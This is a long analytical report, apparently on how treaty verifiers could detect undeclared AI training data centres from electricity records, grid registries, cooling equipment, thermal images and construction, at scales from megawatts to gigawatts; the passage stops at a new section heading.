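Overall accuracy, which Buskirk used to tune his program, is a poor measure for a search like this. A program that cleared all 100,000 buildings would be right 99.999 per cent of the time but would miss the hidden site.

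A verifier could also shorten the list by combining satellite images with power records, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as independent. In the illustration, if checking power records cleared 99 per cent of the wrongly suspected sites, ten would remain.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the same buildings can look suspicious under both methods. A hospital with large chillers, for example, is likely to draw a lot of power steadily. If power records ruled out only 80 per cent of the wrong suspects, 200 would remain. Each additional check is also another chance to rule out the real site by mistake. If two independent checks each correctly flag it nine times out of ten, both will flag it only about eight times out of ten.

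Narrowing the search before anyone looks at photographs is usually more effective. Epoch AI learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and its analysts then read that some were in Madison County. They looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the new buildings with an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana. If reports like these reduce 100,000 candidates to 100, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces about one wrong suspect.

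### What intelligence services could add

Intelligence services can probably find smaller sites than public researchers can. They have informants, intercepted communications and their own satellites, and they rarely publish what they find. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. They consider one study enough to prove that a site of that size can be detected, but not to establish how small a detectable site might be.

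Even the claim about 10,000 needs some qualification, because Clymer's program could recognise large sites in a sample of images, whereas a verifier would have to search a whole country for one. The results Koopmanschap and Barten report do not cover that task, but they make it plausible that a government with better images and more analysts could do it, at least if the owner was not hiding the site.

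Sharper images alone would not solve the problem for smaller sites. The ratings for aircraft and drones already assume centimetre-scale detail, and these methods still fail at 100 kW because a site that size has the same air conditioners as an office. Informants can do more, since they might name a town or even a building, which would help in the same way as the newspaper report on Mississippi.

How much a capable state could hide through active concealment is even less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a gap in their research. Some exotic options look impractical. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, where seawater would replace chillers and cooling towers, but they consider underground sites and sites disguised as industrial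 buildings more likely.

Part of their reasoning also applies at 10 MW. Training hardware fails often, and engineers cannot repair a sealed undersea capsule without raising it. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a run on 10,000 chips would have one about every five hours. Existing undersea facilities are also small. A partly submerged module off Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026, and Microsoft's fully submerged one off Orkney drew only 240 kW.

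A disguised building on land is therefore the more important case for a verifier at this scale, and it is where photographs help least. An intelligence service might still identify the building through an informant or an intercepted message. But other governments may not trust the evidence if the service refuses to reveal its source, and then somebody would have to inspect the building. Inspectors would need to make one visit instead of a thousand, if the suspected state allowed it.

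## Hundreds of megawatts: substations, high-voltage lines and heat

A site of 100 to 700 MW needs more power than the wires that serve ordinary streets and business parks can deliver. Its owner has to build a power plant or connect to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power from power stations to cities. A 10 MW site might pass for a hospital in a utility's records, but few customers draw 300 MW. The verifier therefore has far fewer candidates to check, and working out what a known customer does with its electricity is often harder than finding the customer.

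### From the transmission line to the servers

The supply voltage depends on how much current the cables would have to carry. Grids deliver power over three conductors, for which the current in each is:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

At 13.8 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for local distribution in the United States, 100 MW requires about 4,200 amperes. At 138 kV, a common transmission voltage, it requires about 420 amperes. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts losses in the same wire to a hundredth. A 300 MW site would draw about 1,250 amperes even at 138 kV.

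Servers cannot use such voltages, so the site needs its own substation, with transformers to lower them. Manufacturers build transformers this large to order, and buyers often wait years for delivery. One transformer can weigh more than a hundred tonnes, so the haulage company and the road authorities also learn where it is going. A verifier who could see the manufacturers' order books might learn of a site while it was still under construction. But factories and electricity companies buy the same transformers, so an order identifies a large user of power, not necessarily an AI developer.

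Epoch AI describes American substations as grey slabs with boxes and cables on top. In China and some other countries, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, though the cables still come out of it. An analyst who has studied only American sites could overlook a covered substation.

The grid operator also has to study the connection before it supplies any power. Its engineers use simulations to check whether nearby lines and power stations could serve the new load, including when a line or generator fails. For this they need the site's location, its peak demand and the date it will start drawing power, so they have these details well before the first chip arrives.

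American data centres normally also need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites. An analyst who relied on the generators alone could therefore underestimate the site's power draw.

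Epoch AI puts the typical cost of such a site at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or about $9 billion for 300 MW. Roughly two thirds of that goes on computing equipment. Few owners could spend so much without lenders, suppliers and contractors knowing.

A government can keep all these records from foreigners, and an outside verifier would then depend on informants and overhead images of the equipment.

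### The size at which regulators take notice

Regulators in the United States have begun to track individual large customers because data centres are straining the grid. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, preliminarily defined a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). FERC left out customers that share a connection with a power station because it is dealing with them separately. Texas set a higher threshold of 75 MW in its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6.

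Under the assumptions used here, a 50 MW facility could complete about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. FERC chose its figure for grid planning, but it is close to the power needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The federal rules are still unsettled. FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their treatment of large loads, and all six had proposed new rules by 1 December, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ by region and do not create a national standard. The law firm Bracewell (2026) noted that FERC took no action outside those six regions.

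The proposals from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, are the most useful to a verifier. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of an earlier plan under which PJM could have cut off large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. PJM still went ahead with a Large Load Registry, in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

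In November, PJM asked FERC to let it use the registry as a baseline. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* gives the threshold as 50 MW at a single location, and any request for power above the baseline would require a study. This rule may matter as much as the registry, because a warehouse or factory could not grow into a 300 MW data centre without PJM learning of it, though a smelter that already drew 300 MW would not need a new study.

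New York's grid operator has proposed counting loads together if they are within two miles of each other and electrically close. Under such a rule, an owner could not stay below 50 MW by splitting a site among neighbouring buildings.

These registries could greatly help inspectors, although nobody designed them for arms control. They include factories as well as data centres, and a government could leave out a site it wanted to hide.

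### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Without access to such records, an analyst can still estimate a site's power from photographs of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number of its fans, their diameter and the floor area it covers. Analysts then count the units in a satellite image and calculate:

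IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is the ratio of facility power to IT power when both are at full capacity.

For example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, its model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to 212 MW of cooling at the industry's standard conversion of about 4.4 kW for every 3 gallons a minute. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. If the building has the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google by default, its IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

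The error is usually larger than that. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. But Epoch AI also used these reference estimates to tune the model, so the error at a new site could be larger. It is safer to use Epoch AI's broader estimate that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

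Epoch AI compared more kinds of evidence for the power capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene. Its six sources, including company reports, the cooling equipment and the likely number of chips, gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, which puts even a single building at the scale this section covers.

If an analyst estimates 300 MW and is wrong by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 214 to 420 MW. That would be a serious problem for an agreement that permitted 250 MW and forbade 350. It hardly matters for telling an AI site from an ordinary building, because no hotel or hospital needs even 214 MW.

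Epoch AI expects its survey to have missed some sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing. The survey should be more complete at hundreds of megawatts, because larger sites take up more land and are more likely to appear in the news, but Epoch AI gives no separate figure for sites of that size.

### A thermal image of Rockdale

A visible-light photograph shows how much equipment a site has, but not how much of it is in use. Infrared images can help, since equipment under load is warmer than equipment that is switched off.

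In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine has a capacity of about 700 MW and is one of the largest in the United States. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the image shows separate heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu could tell from these which parts of the campus were running.

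Each pixel covers 3.5 metres, so one of the large fans at Omaha would span less than two pixels. This is coarse compared with the 30-centimetre images Epoch AI uses to count fans, but fine enough to pick out a row of chillers. An analyst could estimate each building's capacity from the cooling equipment visible in the sharper images, then use thermal images to see when the building came into use.

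A training run lasts for weeks or months, so a single image is weak evidence of one. A series would be more useful, and SatVu expects a future group of satellites to allow up to 20 passes a day. But the claims about what the images show come from SatVu, which sells them, and Lagonsin doesn't describe a comparison with the mine's metered consumption. SatVu also knew where the mine was before taking the images.

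A thermal image cannot show what the machines compute, because a megawatt used to mine bitcoin gives off as much heat as one used to train a language model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared satellites could recognise data centres because constantly running chips keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures all day, but a bitcoin mine that runs day and night would also stay within a narrow range.

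### Known sites with unknown consumption

Cryptocurrency mines are among the closest lookalikes at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which identified 137 US mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual capacities of up to 500 MW. A verifier with access could manage this number, since inspectors visiting one site every working day would finish in less than a year. Without access, a verifier can use a mine's capacity as at best a rough guide to its power consumption, and neither figure shows whether the owner has installed AI chips in some of the halls.

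A study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 illustrates the same gap for conventional data centres. Researchers led by Gianluca Guidi of Harvard University checked commercial records against building footprints and satellite images, and confirmed the locations of 403 American hyperscale data centres, the largest class. Operators rarely publish electricity use for individual sites, so the researchers had to estimate it. They put the total for the year to April 2025 at between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours, according to New Atlas' *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*. The high end is almost one and a half times the low end, even though the researchers knew where every building was.

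The central estimate of 82 terawatt-hours a year equals a constant draw of 9.4 GW, or an average of about 23 MW per site. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is therefore unusual even among hyperscale data centres.

The study probably undercounts. The news site Grist points out that the study's 142 facilities in Virginia account for about 15 per cent of the electricity sold in the state, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, says data centres account for 28 per cent of its own Virginia sales. The percentages are not directly comparable, since Dominion counts all data centres and only its own customers, but the difference is large.

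No US federal agency currently tracks how much electricity data centres use. Surveys of electricity sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so data centres are counted with shops and offices. A bill before the Senate would direct the EIA to measure data-centre consumption separately.

The utility still knows how much electricity a grid-connected site uses, because it bills for it, so access to the utility's records would close much of this gap.

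With those records, inspectors could try to compare the power that a site's declared chips should need with the power it actually draws, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A large excess would suggest undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. The method would also be a poor way to find a small number of extra chips at a large site. Another 10,000 H100s would add about 17 MW to a 300 MW load, or 6 per cent, and ordinary changes in the declared chips' workload could easily hide that.

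### Why training makes the power draw swing

More frequent power readings could show more than a monthly total, because large training runs have an unusual rhythm. In each step of a run, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all hold the same updated model, and none can begin the next step until this is done.

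*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how power draw varies during training, using measurements from large training jobs. The chips draw close to their rated power while they calculate, but their draw can fall almost to the idle level while they exchange results. It also dips when the run pauses to save a copy of the model, which protects against hardware failures.

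In a synchronised training run, the power draw of all the chips rises and falls together, whereas in many other large computing loads the fluctuations of individual chips mostly cancel out. If 100,000 chips each switched between high and low power at random moments, their total draw would typically vary by only about 300 chips' worth, roughly the square root of 100,000.

The node measured at Brookhaven drew a median of 7.9 kW during language-model training and 1.86 kW when idle. If 12,500 such nodes, holding 100,000 H100s, all alternated between these two levels together, their total draw would swing by about 75 MW. The swing would be smaller if the chips did not become fully idle. Choukse and colleagues report swings of tens of megawatts within a single data centre and warn of hundreds at the largest scale.

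Choukse and colleagues found that most of the power variation they measured was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three a second. Below 1 hertz, regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines can start to oscillate against each other, and between 1 and 2.5 hertz neighbouring generators can do the same. A load that varies at the right frequency can build up such an oscillation, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The researchers also worry about damage to the shafts of large turbines, but those resonate from about 7 hertz upwards, where the measured variation was weaker.

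An incident in January 2019 suggests how visible swings in a training run's power draw could be. A faulty generating unit in Florida caused a disturbance of about 200 MW, and the resulting oscillations stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues think the synchronised part of a large training load could be much greater than 200 MW.

Whether a grid operator would notice a training run depends on the operator's instruments. Utilities commonly compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A five-minute average covers at least 60 of these swings, so the recorded load would look almost flat. Sensors that take many readings a second would detect the swings, and operators have good reason to install them for a load of hundreds of megawatts. Utilities already limit how quickly a large customer may change its draw. PJM filed further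 rules for large computing loads in November, after an incident in its region on 22 July 2026. Those rules address a different problem, whether such loads stay connected during grid disturbances, but they give operators another reason to watch these customers closely.

The swings would identify training only if the developer left them in place, and developers have strong reasons to remove them. Choukse and colleagues test several ways to protect the grid from the swings, including filler calculations that keep the chips busy during pauses, limits built into the chips, and batteries in the server racks. If such measures become standard, a legal training run could look as steady on the meter as a bitcoin mine. A verifier should therefore treat strong, regular swings as evidence of training, but should not treat a smooth load as evidence against it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues,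 facility-level readings were enough to tell training from inference, but the simulations would need to be repeated with smoothed loads before anyone could rely on them.

### Power generated on site

A utility's sales figures don't include electricity that a data centre's owner generates on site. On-site generation is already common enough to affect national statistics. Grist reports that by June 2026 about 2 GW of gas generators were powering four American data centres, including xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee. Companies have proposed another 143 GW, although only about two dozen of the 74 planned plants have the air permits needed for construction. West Virginia has more than 15 GW of these proposals but none of the 403 sites in the Harvard study.

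Some of the new grid rules would limit this blind spot. PJM wants to let each customer subtract at most 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid use, with some exemptions. But that only affects customers who use the grid. A site that never connected would not need a grid study or get a bill from PJM.

Gas generation leaves other traces. To produce 300 MW of electricity, a plant that converts 40 per cent of its fuel's energy needs 750 MW of gas, which is about 20 cubic metres every second. That requires a pipeline, and the company that runs the pipeline knows where the gas goes. In the United States the turbines also need air-quality permits. Turbines can be seen from above as well, and Epoch AI could identify the ones at Abilene in satellite images.

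A reactor would not need the pipeline, and Scher and Thiergart's comparison with naval reactors fits well at this scale. They give 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, which cooling and electrical losses raise to about 170 MW. A single plant of the largest kind, found on some aircraft carriers, might supply that. Naval reactors also run for many years without refuelling. For a country that can build them, they are probably the best argument that a site could do without outside power.

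But the reactor makes the heat problem worse. Reactors of this type typically turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so one supplying 170 MW would have to produce about 510 MW of heat. Of that, 340 MW would leave the power plant directly, and the other 170 MW would reach the chips as electricity and leave the data centre as heat. The ocean absorbs the reactor's waste heat at sea, but on land the owner would need cooling towers or a large body of water, and a verifier could look for either. Scher and Thiergart include surveillance of off-grid generation among the ways to find secret data centres.

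### Underground sites still have to release heat

Building a site underground can conceal the building's shape and the number of its cooling units, which are the features that Epoch AI's method depends on. However, a 300 MW site still has to release 300 MW of heat somewhere.

The surrounding rock cannot absorb much of the heat, which in 90 days would penetrate only a few metres beyond the tunnel walls. Cooling with air that warms by 15°C would require fans to move about 16,600 cubic metres a second, enough to fill six or seven Olympic swimming pools every second. The warm air would leave through very large vents. Evaporation needs much less airflow but would consume about 120 litres of water a second. If the heat went into river water that warmed by 5°C, the site would need a flow of about 14 cubic metres a second, and the river would be warmer downstream of the outlet.

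Construction would also be hard to miss. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for smaller sites, the 178,000 H100s of a 300 MW facility would occupy about 36,000 square metres, or five football pitches. With five-metre ceilings, building it underground would mean removing 180,000 cubic metres of rock, before counting space for transformers and cooling. A state could explain the excavation as a mine or a military bunker, and satellite images might not disprove this. It would be harder to explain why a bunker gave off as much heat as a large industrial plant.

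Heat is therefore a better clue to an underground site than to a disguised one above ground. Inspectors would want to pay particular attention to places that normally give off a lot of waste heat, such as power stations and heavy industry. An extra 300 MW might not stand out there, so inspectors would have to compare the heat with the plant's declared output.

### What is still in dispute

Scher and Thiergart are the most sceptical about searching for sites, but even they accept that a verifier would probably find a data centre of this size in the open. The dispute is over whether a state could actively conceal one. Epoch AI thinks the massive chillers that a large site needs would be hard to hide, while Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site. The reactors that Scher and Thiergart discuss show that a state could supply the power, but not how it would dispose of the heat.

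Heat is the stronger consideration on the evidence so far. A state can withhold meter records, generate its own electricity and dig a tunnel, but it still has to remove the same amount of heat, and on-site generation adds more. A well-equipped intelligence service would therefore probably notice a hidden site of several hundred megawatts before long, though it might take the site for a legitimate industrial plant. A test could narrow the disagreement by having analysts search for large sites that a cooperating government had disguised, without telling them how many there were or where to look.

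## Several gigawatts: power plants, transmission lines and construction

A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW of electricity, so a 3 GW data centre needs the output of three. Few places have that much to spare. The owner has to build power stations for the site, run new lines to distant ones, or take over a supply that another industry already uses. A verifier with satellite images can follow new construction for a year or more. Taking over an existing supply needs much less construction, which is the best reason to think a state could hide even a site of this size.

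### Power stations and lines for one customer

Meta is planning a 1.5 GW complex on about 570 hectares in Holly Ridge, Louisiana. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* reports that Meta and the electricity company Entergy intend to have three gas-fired power stations there by 2028, with a combined output of 2.3 GW and cost of $3.2 billion.

If the power comes from further away, the lines take up land too. At 345 kV, a common voltage for long-distance lines in the United States, 3 GW requires about 5,000 amperes in each conductor. One circuit usually can't carry that much, so the site would need several, plus a spare in case one failed. Builders typically clear a strip about 45 metres wide for such a line. Over 100 km, a single strip covers 450 hectares. A strip cleared through woodland would be four or five pixels wide even in free satellite images with 10-metre pixels.

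### Three sites under construction

Epoch AI's 2026 entries for three American sites show how much time and money such projects take.

| Site | Land clearing began | IT power in 2026 | Cost so far | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | No further growth |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 1,531 MW and $58.0 billion in early 2027 |
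| Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | 369 MW | $14.0 billion | 2,263 MW and $85.7 billion in mid-2028 |

OpenAI's site in Abilene covers about 350 hectares and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first of its eight buildings was running 16 months after land clearing began, and the last two probably came into use around 1 November 2026. Together the eight can draw about 1.2 GW.

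The electrical equipment at Abilene showed the site's final size early. In January 2026 only two buildings were running, with 206 MW of IT power, but a 1 GW substation already looked nearly complete. The site also has a 360 MW gas plant. Cleanview, a commercial tracker of energy projects, used satellite images to date the start of the plant's construction to December 2024. Lockwood dates the application to build it to January 2025. If both dates are right, construction was visible in satellite images about a month before the application was filed.

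It was harder to tell from above when the machines started work. The third and fourth buildings looked finished on 24 March 2026. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said 200 MW was operating, which matches the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI's analysts had noticed fewer cars parked beside the newer buildings and suspected that those buildings were not yet in full use.

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built Colossus 2 in Memphis much faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after land clearing began. The company placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. An analyst who studied only the site, or only Tennessee's permits, would have missed part of its power supply.

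Epoch AI could check the June figure in several ways. The prospectus that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public implied at least 830 MW for the chip servers, and adding Epoch AI's usual 14 per cent for network equipment and storage gives 946 MW. A secret government project would not publish a prospectus. The analysts also estimated from photographs that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. The agreement is close, but the checks may not be fully independent, because the analysts knew the company's figures when they interpreted the photographs.

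Microsoft's Fairwater site should become the largest of the three, at about 2.9 GW of facility power. Its first building opened in April 2026, almost three years after land clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* lists materials for the new data centre, including 12,000 tonnes of structural steel and about 190 km of underground cable. At 25 tonnes a load, the steel alone would fill about 480 lorries. In May 2026, images showed earthworks for nine more buildings, which had replaced an earlier design.

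In November 2025, Epoch AI used such observations to forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. It later estimated that Colossus 2 passed that mark between April and June, and Abilene between September and November. It also expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027, but now expects May 2028. A verifier with the same evidence would know that a gigawatt site was coming, but could be wrong by several months about when it could begin a large run.

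In all three cases the analysts already knew where to look. They find candidate data centers through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

A verifier without such leads would still have many chances to notice a site during a long construction period. If, for illustration, analysts had a 10 per cent chance of noticing it in any month of construction, they would have a 92 per cent chance of noticing it at least once over 24 months, but only a 34 per cent chance over four months. This calculation overstates their chances because it treats each month as a fresh attempt, and an analyst who has dismissed a site as a factory may well do so again.

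### Company statements checked against photographs

The Federation of American Scientists compared photographs with official records and statements for two smaller sites. One was a 100 MW data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had begun. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground where a road was being built.

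In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that large parts of the building had no foundation, and the steel didn't look nearly complete until August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

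An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already shows two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it points to a data centre. Workers were building houses further east, so a verifier who didn't know Khazna's plans could not have told what the yards were for.

The other site was the first Colossus in Memphis, which draws about 300 MW. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but by April 2025 it had 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. The evidence was a photograph taken on a commissioned flight. The Federation notes that a satellite image would also have worked, which matters for a verifier who is not allowed to fly over another country. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

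The images also helped estimate the site's power supply, because one of its substations looked about as large as another that the local utility had labelled as 150 MW. The utility later confirmed a similar figure. Comparing the substations worked better than Epoch AI's cooling calculations, which gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, but it depended on the utility's label.

An analyst can count the fans in the images but cannot see how fast they turn. The roof hides the chips, though a photograph taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand. Images are better for following construction than for judging how busy a finished site is. The Federation also doubts that analysts could find a very large data centre without already knowing its location, because the buildings may look too generic. Its two cases can't settle this, since both locations were public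 and neither site comes near a gigawatt.

### Using a supply that already exists

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that outsiders probably wouldn't notice if China built the world's biggest data centre. China builds so many factories, he said, that a gigawatt is "a drop in the bucket". He suggested that China could stop production at the world's largest aluminium mill, which he put at more than 5 GW, and run AI chips there instead. He said he didn't know whether anyone could tell, since China could easily build ten other mills to replace the lost metal.

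Patel is right about the national grid. Epoch AI calculates that a 3.3 GW site would use about 0.25 per cent of the electricity generated in China and 0.5 per cent in the United States, but 5 per cent in France and 9 per cent in the United Kingdom. The share in China is too small for anyone to find the site in national statistics.

The effect on the local grid is far larger. For 2026, the regional grid operator planned for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant, the Wisconsin village where Fairwater is located. That is about one and a half times Seattle's average use. A new site would therefore be obvious to the local grid operator. Converting a smelter would avoid this, because the local grid already carries the load.

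Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, so a smelter's power draw follows from its output:

average power = tonnes per year × 14 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours

Patel's 5 GW figure looks too high for a single smelter and may describe a group of plants. Alba in Bahrain, one of the world's largest smelters, makes about 1.6 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 2.6 GW. A 5 GW smelter would make about 3.1 million tonnes, or around 4 per cent of world output. Patel's argument doesn't depend on the figure, since 2.6 GW would still run most of a 3 GW data centre.

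A smelter that draws 3 GW makes about 1.9 million tonnes of aluminium a year. World output is around 73 million tonnes, so there cannot be more than 38 smelters of that size, and there are probably only a handful. That makes the treaty proposal to inspect smelters look practical at this size.

Steelworks fit the argument less well. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap, needs roughly half a megawatt-hour of electricity per tonne. A steelworks that used 3 GW constantly would have to melt more than 50 million tonnes a year, far more than any steelworks produces. Steelworks with blast furnaces get most of their energy from coal.

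Some hydroelectric dams generate enough electricity for a training run that draws several gigawatts. The Three Gorges Dam in China averages about 11 GW in a typical year. But its electricity already goes to cities and factories, which would need power from somewhere else, and the data centre would still need a building. Patel mentioned an estimate that bitcoin miners once drew 10 GW in the region around the dam, which he said also has coal, nuclear and renewable power. The estimate is probably too high, because miners worldwide drew about 10 to 15 GW in 2021.

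### What a conversion would change

A conversion could leave a smelter's power lines and steady consumption as they were, but the cooling would have to change. In a smelter, nearly half of the electrical energy is stored in the metal. The rest becomes heat, and because the process runs at about 960°C, much of that heat rises through vents in the roof. Chips turn almost all of their energy into heat and have to stay below about 100°C, so a converted smelter would release roughly twice as much heat from the same supply and would need outdoor cooling equipment. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. At that rate, a 3 GW site would need about 1,400.

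A thermal image would show the heat at the new cooling equipment instead of along the smelter's long roofs. Nobody has published a test of this on a disguised site, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of working data centres as a subject for future research.

A large river would make the heat harder to find. The Yangtze carries an average of about 14,000 cubic metres of water a second past the Three Gorges Dam, so 3 GW of heat would warm it by only 0.05°C once mixed in. The heat would be hard to see in a thermal image except near the outlet, and an analyst would have to know where the outlet was.

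Deliveries would change as well. A smelter the size of Alba takes in about 3 million tonnes of alumina (refined ore) a year, or more than 8,000 tonnes a day. After a conversion, the site would receive racks of chips instead of alumina. Abilene's roughly 400,000 chips would fill about 5,600 racks of 72 chips each, and a 3 GW site would need nearly three times as many.

Traders might also notice the missing metal, unless the state replaced it as Patel suggests. Replacement smelters would need their own power lines and buildings. Verifiers who investigated only new construction would find genuine smelters, so they would need to visit the old ones too.

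Companies have already converted industrial sites, but they did so openly. xAI put the first Colossus in a former appliance factory and reportedly built it in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the existing substation supplied only 8 of the site's 300 MW. The bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, is closer to what Patel describes, because it was built beside a closed aluminium smelter that already had a strong grid connection. The mine's chillers still stood out in SatVu's thermal image.

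A conversion would remove much of the evidence that power lines would provide and shorten the construction period, but it would leave the new cooling equipment and the lost production as evidence. Analysts who compared images from before and after would have a good chance of seeing that the site had changed, though they might not be able to prove what it had become.

### The precedent of Oak Ridge

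The nearest precedent for a secret project with a very large electricity supply is Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The plants drew roughly 300 MW at their peak in 1945, about 1 per cent of American electricity. Popular accounts sometimes put the share at one seventh, but that would have been around 4 GW, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public electricity company, had only about 2.5 GW of capacity.

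Oak Ridge was a far smaller electrical load than the sites now under construction. Two of the eight buildings at Abilene can draw about as much power. Oak Ridge was still enormous for its time, with some 24,000 hectares of land and tens of thousands of workers, yet the government kept its purpose from the public until August 1945. The Tennessee Valley Authority also supplied aluminium works that made metal for aircraft, which gave an ordinary explanation for the authority's growing power output.

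This is weak evidence that a state could hide a gigawatt site today. German and Japanese aircraft could not reach Tennessee to photograph Oak Ridge, and the first successful spy satellite flew only in 1960. Wartime censorship kept the project out of the newspapers. Even so, the Soviet Union learned about the bomb project from its spies, one of whom, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge. Epoch AI calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt", because a project on the scale of today's data centres is much harder to keep secret.

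Oak Ridge is better evidence that a government can hide what a site is for than that it can hide the site itself. Local people could hardly miss the construction, but most of the workers did not know what the plants made.

### From finding the site to establishing its purpose

At several gigawatts, a verifier is likely to find the site, or at least have it on a short list of large industrial sites. Establishing what the machines there are doing is much harder. After three years of images of Fairwater, Epoch AI still describes OpenAI and Microsoft only as its "likely" users. Epoch AI names three companies as users of Colossus 2, but it relies on reports of business deals for the two outside customers, whom photographs could not have identified.

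A site's computing capacity can be uncertain even when its power is known. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a correction in November 2026 to its estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell by 45 per cent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because the analysts revised their view of which chips were inside.

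A forbidden run could also occupy a small part of a permitted site. The worked case of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 54 MW, less than 2 per cent of a 3 GW facility's capacity, and would go unnoticed within the 600 to 1,200 MW that such a site typically leaves unused.

A state could admit to having a 3 GW data centre but claim that its chips were only answering users' questions. Inspectors could not check that claim from outside.

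## Whether splitting a run across sites makes it easier to hide

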